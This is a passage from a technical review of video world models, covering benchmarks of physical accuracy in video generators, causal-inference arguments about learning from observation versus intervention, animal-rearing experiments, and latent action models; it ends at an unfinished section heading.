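$$S = 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P$$

if $C$ is at least 80. Below 80, the physics part counts as zero. The throw in the example would get 57.5 with a coherence score of 100 and only 11.25 with a score of 75. This gate prevents a model from earning physics points for a video in which the ball vanishes or turns into two.

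### Results of the exam

Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, had the highest average total, 57.76:

| Generator | Total | Physics alone | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 98.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | 54.9 | 49.1 | 91.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.5 | 35.4 | 90.1 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 69.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.7 | 33.1 | 75.9 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 25.8 | 77.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 75.2 |
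| CogVideoX1.5 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 50.0 |

The "physics alone" column includes videos that failed the gate. Without the gate, VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on visual reasoning, would rank above Cosmos 3 Super on physics.

About 15 of Seedance's 57.76 points are for coherence, and a perfectly coherent model would get 15 even if it earned no points for physics. Most of Seedance's other points are partial credit, so its score isn't the percentage of tested laws it obeyed. The thrown ball in the example gets almost the same total as Seedance, although it peaks 60% too high.

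Averaging the totals of all eight generators shows large differences between categories:

| Category | Experiments | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Liquids at rest and floating | 3 | 67.7 |
| Sand and draining | 2 | 50.6 |
| Pendulums | 4 | 50.3 |
| Surface tension and thick liquids | 4 | 45.0 |
| Optics | 5 | 40.0 |
| Rolling, friction and balance | 6 | 40.0 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 6 | 32.4 |
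| Falls, throws and collisions | 5 | 27.8 |
| Melting and freezing | 5 | 19.9 |

Some of these differences come from how strictly the exam scores each experiment. Every generator scored above 93 on a U-shaped tube in which the liquid should settle at the same level on both sides, but a video in which the levels differed by a fifth of the picture's height would still get about 92 for physics. In another experiment, water in a glass should expand by 9% as it freezes, but a video in which the level never rises would still get about 96. Wan 2.2 averaged 95.8 for physics on this experiment, but its total was zero because the judge gave all its videos a coherence score of 0. MiniMax H3 had almost the same physics score and passed the coherence check, so its total of 96.2 doesn't show that its ice expanded.

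The free-fall test is much stricter, since an error of 10% halves the score. All the available videos passed the check that the ball was visible and easy to follow, but their average physics score was only 13.9 because the ball fell recognisably but with the wrong acceleration.

None of the eight models earned any physics points for a floating block of ice that melts and releases a stone. The water level should drop, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while it floats with the ice but only its own volume, which is less water, once it sinks. Seedance scored 95.6 when the ice contained no stone, a case where the level should stay the same. It may leave the level unchanged whatever is in the ice, although a change too small to measure also scores zero on the exam.

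Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 animations computed from the correct laws, and these animations scored 97.5 on average. They also asked people to rate 320 of the generated videos. The exam ranked pairs of videos in the same order as the human reference ratings in 51.6% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a vision-language model judging the physics directly. Two people agreed in 56.6% of cases, so human ratings are not a very reliable standard either.

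The exam left out several leading generators, including Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, Kling, Runway and Grok. Physics-IQ Verified covers Sora 2 and Grok, and a third test covers Kling and Runway, but neither includes Veo.

### Recovering gravity, friction and viscosity

The third test measures physical constants in ordinary units. For *WorldBench* (2026), Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues filmed falling objects, blocks sliding down ramps and steel balls sinking through thick liquids. A checkerboard in the background gave a known length, which video alone lacks, and the objects stayed at a fixed distance from the camera. From the real videos, the program recovered a gravitational acceleration of 9.78 m/s², very close to the true value of 9.81.

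The team then had generators continue the experiments. These are the results for gravity on computer-rendered scenes, with the spread between videos:

| Generator | Dropped objects (m/s²) | Thrown objects (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.6 |
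| CogVideoX | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 1.6 |

The average gravity for dropped objects in Cosmos-2.5's videos was close to the correct value, but it varied so much between videos that no single conversion could correct them all. Cosmos-2.5 also had an advantage over the other five models because it received a short clip, while they received a single image, which doesn't show velocity.

A generator can show too low an acceleration and still get the form of the law right. For example, a correct fall shown at about 35% of normal speed would also give Runway's 1.2 m/s². Upadhyay and colleagues found that objects usually followed realistic paths but with the wrong acceleration. Slow motion can't explain CogVideoX's negative average, however, which means its dropped objects tended to accelerate upwards.

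The team also reports that models performed similarly on real and rendered scenes, and takes this as evidence that unfamiliar graphics did not cause their errors. The results were not similar on every measurement, however. For dropped objects, Cosmos-2.5 produced an acceleration of 4.8 m/s² on the filmed scenes and 10.5 m/s² on the rendered ones.

For friction, the program measured a block's acceleration $a$ down a ramp at angle $\theta$ and calculated

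$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}$$

On rendered scenes, the average error in the friction coefficient $\mu$ ranged from 0.22 for Cosmos-2.5 to 0.44 for Kling. These errors are large compared with real values for wood and plastic, which lie between about 0.05 and 0.5. Most models at least made rubber slow a block more than plastic did.

Viscosity was harder for the models to get right. Honey is more than ten times as viscous as glycerine, so a steel ball should sink through it at roughly a tenth of the speed. In most comparisons, the models gave the thicker liquid the higher viscosity at a rate close to chance.

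### Why generators fail

The evidence suggests that generators sometimes fail because they lack the relevant knowledge, sometimes because they misread the prompt, and sometimes because they happen to produce a bad sample.

Sora 2's improvement with better prompts and the throwing experiment both show that how well a generator follows the prompt affects its score. If a generator throws the ball at 60 degrees instead of 45, the correct ratio is $\tan 60°/4 = 0.43$. The exam then gives only 0.35 for the ratio, although the ball obeys gravity perfectly. However, Wan 2.2 did slightly worse with better prompts.

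The sampling method also affects how physically accurate a generated video is. *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes a method that generates 16 continuations and uses another model's features to choose one. This raised scores on the original Physics-IQ by 5 to 11 points, depending on the generator and the choosing model, and combining four choosing models added another 4 to 5. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2 to select and steer samples, and reports a Physics-IQ score of 62.64%. It concludes that part of the shortfall comes from how videos are sampled, not only from what the generators learned.

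These gains show that the generators can produce more physically accurate videos than they usually do, but not that they can identify which of their videos are correct. If one video in ten is correct, a set of 16 contains at least one correct video about 81% of the time, and a perfect selector would find it. Much of the knowledge of physics then comes from the selector. A generator that had learned how a ball falls should get nearly every sample right, since there is only one correct outcome.

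A failure most likely reflects missing knowledge when the scene is simple, the prompt is clear and the failure recurs across many samples. The viscosity results fit this description fairly well, because the models failed to distinguish the liquids across dozens of test videos. A tendency to generate slow motion could explain low free-fall accelerations in metres per second squared, but not the wrong ratios in Gao's exam.

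### Whether physics improved in 2025 and 2026

Headline scores rose from 29.5% in January 2025 to 62.64% a year later, but the later score depends on choosing among samples, so the rise may overstate progress. Scores from different tests can't be compared, because a score of 100 means different things. In Physics-IQ, it means that generated videos match a recording as closely as a second real take does, whereas in Gao's exam it means perfect coherence and no measured error.

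The fairest comparison over time uses the original Physics-IQ with a single frame as input and no selection. Runway Gen 3 had the best such score in January 2025, at 22.8. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in an October 2025 run, and Wan 2.2 scored 35.4 in the 2026 audit. Scores on the test have improved, but some of the gain may come from steadier cameras or from matching the irrelevant motion that the audit later removed.

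The tests also rank generators differently. In Physics-IQ Verified, HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored slightly higher than Wan 2.2, which scored higher than Cosmos 3 Nano. Gao's exam reversed the order, with a larger version of Cosmos 3 ahead of Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 last of the three. Scores within Gao's exam do offer some evidence of progress. CogVideoX1.5, one of the older models, scored 17.8 for physics alone, while Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance announced in July 2026, scored 51.1.

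## The argument that watching cannot reveal cause and effect

A model could do well on every test of physical accuracy and still be a poor basis for planning. A planner has to compare the futures that would follow from each of its possible actions. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car about to turn left across traffic at a junction. The car can wait, creep forward or accelerate, and other drivers will respond differently to each. A recording shows only what one driver did, and that driver chose the action for particular reasons.

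Critics of observation-only learning argue that it is not enough for planning, because planning requires predicting the effects of interventions. In an intervention, someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. Recordings don't in general determine what an intervention would do, no matter how many there are. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* says that scaling world models "needs interventions, not just more clips".

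The premise about planning is hard to dispute, and the premise about recordings is a theorem under certain assumptions. The disagreement is therefore over whether ordinary video meets those assumptions.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define each level mathematically:

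| Level | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How likely is the disease in someone with this symptom? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Doing | If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Imagining otherwise | I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone anyway? | $P(y_{x'} \mid x, y)$ |

$do(x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to $x$, overriding whatever normally determines it, while everything else works as before. The subscript in $y_{x'}$ marks an outcome in an imagined world where $X$ was $x'$ instead.

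Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical drug that helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with a symptom that happens to occur only in resistant patients. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The hospital's records can be used to forecast accurately who will survive, but anyone who mistook the difference in survival for the drug's effect would give it to everybody.

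### A curtain, a lamp and a hidden timer

In a simpler case, the ambiguity is complete. In world A, closing a curtain switches on a lamp, perhaps through a sensor on the rail. In world B, a hidden timer closes the curtain and switches on the lamp. In both worlds the curtain is closed half the time, and the lamp is on exactly when the curtain is closed.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of footage with curtain closed and lamp on | 50% | 50% |
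| Share of footage with curtain open and lamp off | 50% | 50% |
| $P(\text{on} \mid \text{closed})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $P(\text{on} \mid do(\text{closed}))$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $P(\text{on} \mid do(\text{open}))$ | 0 | 0.5 |

The recordings are identical, so a perfect predictor trained in one world would also be perfect in the other. The worlds differ only when someone moves the curtain by hand at a random moment. The lamp then follows the curtain in world A, but in world B it still follows the timer, which keeps it on half the time.

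In world B's recordings, a closed curtain always means that the timer has fired. A model that learns from these recordings and then closes the curtain itself can therefore wrongly predict that the lamp is on. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions, because the model mistakes its own action for evidence about the world. The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, but that requires a causal model, which the recordings don't provide.

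Anyone in the room could find out which world they are in by waiting until the lamp is off and then closing the curtain. If the lamp comes on, they are in world A. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that there are families of environments in which all recordings look the same, but one well-chosen action reveals which environment the learner is in and therefore which choices are best.

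### What the hierarchy theorem proves

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that the curtain is not a freak case. Write $M \sim_1 M'$ if two causal models agree on the probability of everything an observer could see, and $M \sim_2 M'$ if they also agree on the result of every intervention. For every model $M$ there is another model $M'$ such that

$$M \sim_1 M' \quad \text{but not} \quad M \sim_2 M'$$

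The proof uses much the same method as world B, replacing the influences between variables with one hidden cause that drives them all and produces the same observations. If nothing in $M$ influences anything else, the proof instead adds an influence that doesn't show up in the observations. The full theorem also covers the step from doing to imagining otherwise. That step has exceptions, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

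The theorem applies to models with finitely many variables and no causal loops, which isn't much of a restriction for digital video. More importantly, it assumes that the data contain no interventions, and it counts every rival model, however far-fetched. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is not a general impossibility result, because observations combined with modest assumptions about the causal structure often determine the effect of an action. Optimists about video can therefore accept the theorem and argue that real footage contains interventions, or that a learner can rule out the far-fetched models.

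### Footage of other people's actions

Nobody touches the curtain in the recordings from worlds A and B, but real footage often shows people drawing curtains or cats pulling on them. A single clip of a closed curtain beside a dark lamp would rule out world A. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point about text in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational," they write, because the results of an experiment are still experimental when someone else reads about them.

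This is the best reply to the argument, but whether it works depends on why the filmed person acted. Suppose the timer keeps the lamp on from dusk to dawn, half of each day, and the residents now close the curtain themselves. If they do so at random times, the lamp is on after half of the closings, and a learner correctly estimates 0.5. If 90% of the closings happen after dark and the camera can't see the sky, the learner estimates 0.9. More footage of the same residents won't correct this. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proves that, for AI agents made of several modules, accuracy on recordings cannot remove the error when hidden factors influence both the action and the outcome.

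If the sky is visible before the curtain closes, the learner can treat dark and light separately and weight each by how common it is:

$$P(\text{on} \mid do(\text{closed})) = \underbrace{1}_{\text{dark}} \times 0.5 + \underbrace{0}_{\text{light}} \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

This calculation works only if somebody sometimes closes the curtain in daylight. Otherwise the learner has no value for the second term.

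*WhatIf* (2026) states the general conditions for a model that takes actions as input. Given the history $h$ that the model has access to, prediction and intervention agree,

$$P(\text{next state} \mid a, h) = P(\text{next state} \mid do(a), h)$$

if four assumptions hold:

- Nothing outside the history influences both the choice of action and the outcome.
- Each action of interest sometimes occurs after each history of interest.
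- An action that someone chose has the same result as the same action imposed from outside.
- Imposing the action doesn't change how the rest of the world works.

The first assumption fails when people in the video act on information that the video doesn't show. A hidden property such as an object's mass doesn't violate it by itself. But movers who packed the boxes themselves will put the ones full of books on a trolley and carry the others, so the footage will suggest that any box is easy to carry. Similarly, drivers at a junction may turn because an oncoming driver has waved them through. If the camera misses the wave, a model could learn that oncoming cars stop for anyone who turns.

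Accidents are more informative than skilled actions for this reason. When a child knocks over a glass, the cause usually has little to do with how full the glass was, whereas a skilled person chooses actions that suit the scene. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a model trained on such skilled demonstrations can reproduce the usual outcome while ignoring the action. The survey recommends data that include failed actions and points where the same situation leads to different choices. Online video includes plenty of failures, but people also choose what to upload. If someone films ten attempts at a jump and posts only the one that worked, the footage overstates how often the jump succeeds.

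*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes that seeing and doing coincide in simulators and many tabletop robot setups, where a log records everything the controller knew and did. For human video they generally don't, because the recording leaves out much of what the person knew, and another model has to infer the actions. (These inferred actions include the latent actions that some developers use to train on unlabelled video.)

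### Time order and known mechanisms

Video also records the order of events, which rules out some causes. If the lamp lights a second after the curtain closes, the lamp didn't make the curtain close. But a hidden timer that controls both could have a one-second delay built in, so the order of events can't rule out a common cause or distinguish world A from world B.

Knowledge of mechanisms can rule out some of those too. A learner that has seen thousands of rooms may have learned that lamps respond to switches and timers but rarely to curtains. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that where scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian mechanics, they can compute the effect of any intervention. For example, someone who knows how billiard balls collide can predict the result of a shot that nobody has filmed.

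This reply works best for simple mechanics, where the motion usually reveals the forces that matter. It assumes that the model has learned the mechanism and not just a pattern that accompanies it. The most accurate model of planetary orbits, for example, represented the ellipse better than the force, but a planner would need the force to push a planet off course.

Language models show a similar gap between forecasting and predicting the effects of interventions. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested them on simulated worlds with many interacting agents. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but not at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. Most models predicted the direction better than chance, but nearly all estimated the size of the effect less accurately than a rule that always predicts no effect. Those worlds contain no video, so the result is only indirect evidence about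 video generators.

### Learning how to experiment from recordings

A model may not need to learn every causal fact from recordings if it can learn from them how to discover such facts. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with systems of five variables whose connections changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to test its effects, then chose the best action for raising one particular variable. The learning agent never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's next action from recordings.

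In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, the agent had to act for itself, and changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent ran experiments, discovered the new connection and came close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best ones more often than those of simpler rules, including rules based on correlations. In another version with ten variables, the agent also experimented correctly on sets of variables that it had never seen tested by an expert.

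Lampinen and colleagues show that passive training can prepare an agent to work out cause and effect in a new system with a few actions of its own. Their result doesn't refute the claim that observations leave causes undetermined, because the agent still had to act at test time; watching the new system was not enough. Such training would be enough for a robot that can safely try things, but not for one that must get its first attempt right.

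The experiment also met conditions that ordinary video often violates. The expert worked through the variables in a fixed order from a random starting point, so it had no hidden reasons for its tests. The recordings listed every action in the same form that the agent would later use. The systems were small and had no causal loops. A film of a chemist at work shows something like an experiment, but it doesn't include a list of actions that a robot could carry out.

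In one test, explanations supplied some of the information missing from the training data. Every rewarding object in the data stood out by its colour, shape and texture at once, so it was impossible to tell from the data which feature mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning only shape went on to choose objects by shape. Captions could conceivably help video generators in the same way, although most describe what happens and not why.

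### What a capable agent must have learned

Another line of research starts from an agent that already performs well and works out what it must know. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The theorem requires the following:

- The agent makes a decision that affects its score but not the environment, as in a diagnosis or a bet.
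- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent scores within $\delta$ of the best possible result after every local intervention, and after every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value.
- The description of the environment includes all common causes, though the agent needn't observe them.

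Under these conditions, the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. This holds for almost all environments, except some finely tuned ones. The model's error is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, although the model may omit weak causal links.

An agent's decisions can reveal its causal model, as the curtain example shows. Suppose an agent bets on the lamp and wins 2 pounds for correctly calling "on" and 3 pounds for correctly calling "off". It knows that someone will close the curtain by hand with probability $q$ and otherwise hold it open. In world A the lamp is on with probability $q$, so "on" is the better bet when $2q > 3(1-q)$, or $q > 0.6$. In world B the lamp is on half the time regardless of $q$, so "off" is always better. An agent that bets well for every $q$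 must therefore switch from "off" to "on" at $q = 0.6$ in world A but always bet "off" in world B, so we can tell from its bets which world it has learned about.

The theorem doesn't establish where that knowledge could come from. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. So if video doesn't identify the relevant causes, no agent trained on it alone can be robust in this sense. An agent that was this robust after training only on video would prove that the video had been enough to identify them.

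A second theorem covers agents whose actions change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, with $n$ greater than 1. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and each of which it can reach from any other. There are at least two actions, and the rules never change. The agent's choices then determine the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

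$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, this is about 0.11. With $n = 501$ it falls to about 0.03.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a push topples a block 70% of the time. One goal is for at most $k$ of 100 pushes to topple it, and the other is for more than $k$. A competent agent picks the second goal when $k$ is well below 70 and the first when $k$ is well above, so the value of $k$ at which it switches reveals the 70%. Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states, even though those agents failed completely at some goals. The agents had learned from records of random actions, so no hidden factor had influenced which actions were taken.

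However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Pursuing new goals in a fixed environment also requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed one. For example, if a button closes the curtain and lights the lamp at the same moment, an agent can use the button without knowing whether the curtain controls the lamp.

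This is hard to apply to video because it assumes that the agent observes everything, and a camera shows only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption for agents with $\delta$ below one half, but only when their goals refer to the true state. When the goals refer to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. A model that people judge by how its frames look is closer to the case where goals refer to observations.

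Neither theorem shows that the agent stores a model in any recognisable form. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the 2024 result does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the causal model internally. That result also relies on unlimited exact queries to the agent, and it is not yet known how many ordinary trials would be enough.

### The case for physically viable world models

In *Physically Viable World Models* (May 2026), Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues applied the argument to physics. They hold that predicting observations better does not guarantee correct answers about interventions, however large the model, because different physical systems can look the same until someone acts on them. For example, a steel ball and a wooden one can look nearly identical at the top of a ramp, but one may knock over a cup at the bottom and the other may not. They propose building a separate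 model for each question, containing only the physical quantities that could change the answer.

The evidence offered for this is a set of tests comparing three kinds of model with physics simulations. GPT-5.5 predicted outcomes from still images. It usually named the right effects, but it often said only that a water-filled cup might tip when it did tip in the simulation. The video generator LTX-2 continued two scenes from their first frame and got the contact between objects wrong in both. V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts features from actions, planned how a robot arm should push a wall, but its plans didn't adapt reliably when the wall's material changed to concrete.

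These tests illustrate the position more than they establish it. Thorpe and colleagues judged the results mainly by inspection and didn't compare models trained with and without interventions. The most detailed prompt given to GPT-5.5 named the ball's material but not the cup's weight or the table's friction, so "might tip" was arguably the right answer. V-JEPA 2-AC had already trained on some robot actions, so its failure can't be due to learning from watching alone.

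Thorpe and colleagues also concede that the dynamics may be recoverable from full access to the state, varied interventions, targeted measurements or strong assumptions about physics. One of their own demonstrations shows how little intervention this can take. A simulated robot has to pour half a glass of an unknown liquid. It first makes a test pour with a fixed motion, and a program searches for the viscosity that best explains how quickly the receiving glass fills, when the liquid first arrives, and how much stays behind or spills. The robot uses that estimate to plan the real pour.

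All four of those measurements could also be made from a video of someone else pouring the same liquid, and would give the same estimate, provided the video showed how the glass moved and how large it was. The robot's advantage is that it can do a test pour whenever it encounters a new liquid, while a learner that only watches needs someone to have already filmed one.

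## Experiments that compare watching with acting

A robot that makes its own test pour has three advantages over a model that watches someone else's. It has a record of how it moved, it chooses what to do and where to look, and it may have sensors that register force or touch. Engineers can supply each of these separately. For example, a log of a robot's commands lets a model learn from actions it didn't choose, and video from a head camera shows views the wearer chose but doesn't record commands or forces. Many experiments in which acting works better than watching change more than one of these at once, so it's often unclear which one made the difference.

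### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day that they spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanical linkage moved its partner, which was kept from walking, in the same way, so both received equivalent visual input. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop beneath one side and an apparently deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but their partners showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

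Riding in the carousel might have discouraged the second kitten from responding to what it saw. Hein and colleagues tested this in 1970 by letting each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while the apparatus carried it. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. A general reluctance to move can't explain the difference, since it would have affected the tests of both eyes.

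Walk and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the carried kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. They repeated the experiment with kittens that couldn't walk but had something to interest them. Some watched toy cars race around a track, and others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. The kittens that paid more attention learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had just as much light but less to attend to did not. Unlike the go-cart, the toy cars gave the kittens no control, so attentive watching seems to have been enough. Attention might also explain the result with the two eyes, if kittens look around less while being carried.

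Experiments on people gave similarly mixed results. Held and Bossom (1961) had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those in a wheelchair pushed by an experimenter did not. Held and Mikaelian (1964) let people steer the wheelchair themselves, and they still didn't adapt, so controlling where they went wasn't enough in that experiment, and walking itself seemed to matter. But other laboratories found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, or even without moving at all. By the late 1970s, the usual view was that self-generated movement helps but isn't essential.

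How much of this applies to machines depends on why the carried kittens failed. If it was because they weren't paying attention, the experiment has little bearing on video models, because training calculates a loss for every clip it uses. If it was because they couldn't connect their own movements with changes in what they saw, they were in much the same position as a video generator trained without action records.

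The carried kittens may still have perceived depth. The cliff test relies on how a kitten moves, so it can't distinguish a kitten that doesn't see the drop from one that sees it but hasn't learned how to respond. Researchers can test perception and action separately in a network, and probes have found depth information in generators that never acted.

### Chicks raised with one object

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University controls everything that newly hatched chicks see. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) used data from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with a screen at each end. In the first week, the chicks saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from 11 new ranges of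 angles while the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, so they recognised it from the new angles.

The team then built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving around in it and trained neural networks on them. A simple classifier using the networks' features identified the object from new angles 68.5% to 82.6% of the time, depending on the training method. However, untrained networks already scored 60.1% to 76.1%, depending on their size. The classifier also received labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas the chicks received no labels. Training still raised the smallest network's score from 60.1% to 88.9% with the best method.

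In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested which kinds of movement matter. They trained transformers on 80,000 images from a similar virtual chamber, then showed them 16 new objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained transformers gave similar features to objects of the same colour. After training, all but the smallest grouped the objects by shape instead.

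The team then restricted the agent's movements. In one version it couldn't turn its head away from the object, and in another it jumped between 49 positions without showing the views in between. Other versions limited it to positions along a line towards the object or a line across the chamber. The transformers mostly failed to learn shape under these restrictions. One size of transformer succeeded in 9 of 10 extra runs with free movement and in 4 of 10 when the agent could only change position sideways.

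The networks in this experiment learned from images saved earlier by an agent that moved at random, so the result isn't evidence that a model has to act. The networks needed footage from a camera that moved in varied ways, but it didn't matter who moved it. An animal gets such views by walking around, while a video model depends on what people have filmed, much of it with a camera that hardly moves.

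Structure built into the network can also compensate for limited views. Convolutional networks learned shape in every restricted condition except the one in which the team shuffled the order of the images. Random colour changes to the training images also helped the transformers. In a separate test with footage from people's head cameras, transformers trained without such changes grouped objects by colour. "Shape" here means only that objects of the same shape get similar features. The tests didn't measure depth or size.

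Freedom to move isn't enough for chicks to learn to recognise objects. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks recognised objects with visible surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

Some of what chicks know may not come from experience, which limits the comparison with machines. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks that grew up with virtual objects that teleported while out of sight. They still behaved as if hidden objects continue to exist and move normally. A network that starts from random weights has no evolved expectations, so it would probably learn from the same experience that objects teleport. However, the 2024 comparison of chicks and networks cites evidence that chicks must see slow, smooth motion to develop object permanence.

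### Inferring the missing actions

Most online video has no record of the actions it shows. Latent action models try to fill this gap by inferring a code for whatever happened between two frames. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes them as a link between models that learn what changes and models that learn what happens when an agent acts. The usual method works like this:

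1. An inverse model receives two consecutive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and outputs a code $z$.
2. A forward model receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error $\|o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1}\|^2$.
4. A restriction on the code, such as added noise or a small set of allowed values, discourages the inverse model from passing on a copy of the second frame.
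5. A much smaller set of recordings with known actions then teaches another network to translate between the codes and real commands.

XFactor's camera code works in a similar way, but its scenes are static, so only the camera could change the picture. Latent actions also work well when the agent causes almost all the changes, as when a robot arm moves in front of a plain wall.

### When a passing car counts as an action

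Suppose the robot arm stands next to a window, and a car drives into view as the arm moves. The first frame doesn't show the car, so the forward model can predict it only from the code. Suppose also that ignoring the arm's movement adds 1 unit to the squared error and ignoring the car adds 9, because the car changes many more pixels. If the code has room for only one of them, training favours encoding the car, since that leaves an error of 1 instead of 9. The code then doesn't record what the arm did, and a robot that used it to plan would be choosing whether a car drives past instead of how to move its arm.

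Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for fully linear models in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. They proved that if the background varies enough, every code that minimises the error contains information about the background of the next frame. The proof doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, so they also tested LAPA, a latent action model for robots, on pairs of videos in which different-looking robots perform the same motion.

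They gave the inverse model a current frame with one robot and a next frame with the other. From the resulting code, the forward model drew something close to the second robot. If the code had described only motion, the model would have drawn the first robot in its new position, so the code was also carrying the robot's appearance. The forward model's squared error was more than five times as high as in normal use when measured against the first robot's true next frame, but only about one and a half times as high when measured against the second robot's.

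Lee and colleagues split the average strength of this background noise into two factors:

$$P(\text{background changes}) \times \text{average squared change in the features when it does}$$

Developers can choose features that respond less to motion irrelevant to the task, such as passing cars. A latent action model that used DINOv2 features focused more on the parts of the image relevant to the robot's task than one that used pixels. This is an advantage for models that predict features, if the features keep the information the task requires.

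### How much a few action labels help

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much distractions affect control. The experiments used four simulated bodies, including a humanoid, with 5,000 recordings of each. The distractions were videos playing in the background, camera shake and changes in the bodies' colour. The standard latent action method did poorly under these conditions.

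The team improved it by predicting features instead of pixels and by inferring codes from frames up to ten steps apart. They also enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, because a small code, though meant to exclude irrelevant information, can fill up with background motion and leave no room for the action. Together with randomly altered images, these changes reduced a probe's error in reading the true actions from the codes about eightfold. But the agent's performance at most doubled, because the large codes also described everything else that moved.

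A few action labels helped much more. All the methods needed some labels at the end to translate codes into commands. Nikulin and colleagues also used these labels earlier, to train the codes to predict the true actions. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, their agent reached 44% of the performance of one that learned by imitation from fully labelled data. Both agents had the same footage, so this is close to a direct test of how much recorded actions help, although the agents also used different learning methods.

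The results were worse when the footage showed other bodies. The team trained on three of the bodies, with no labels for the fourth, then added a few labelled recordings of the fourth. Labels again improved the latent action method, but it did no better overall than an agent that learned only from the few labelled recordings. This is a reason for caution about training robots on videos of people, although human hands and robot grippers may have more in common than a simulated cheetah and a humanoid.

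### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

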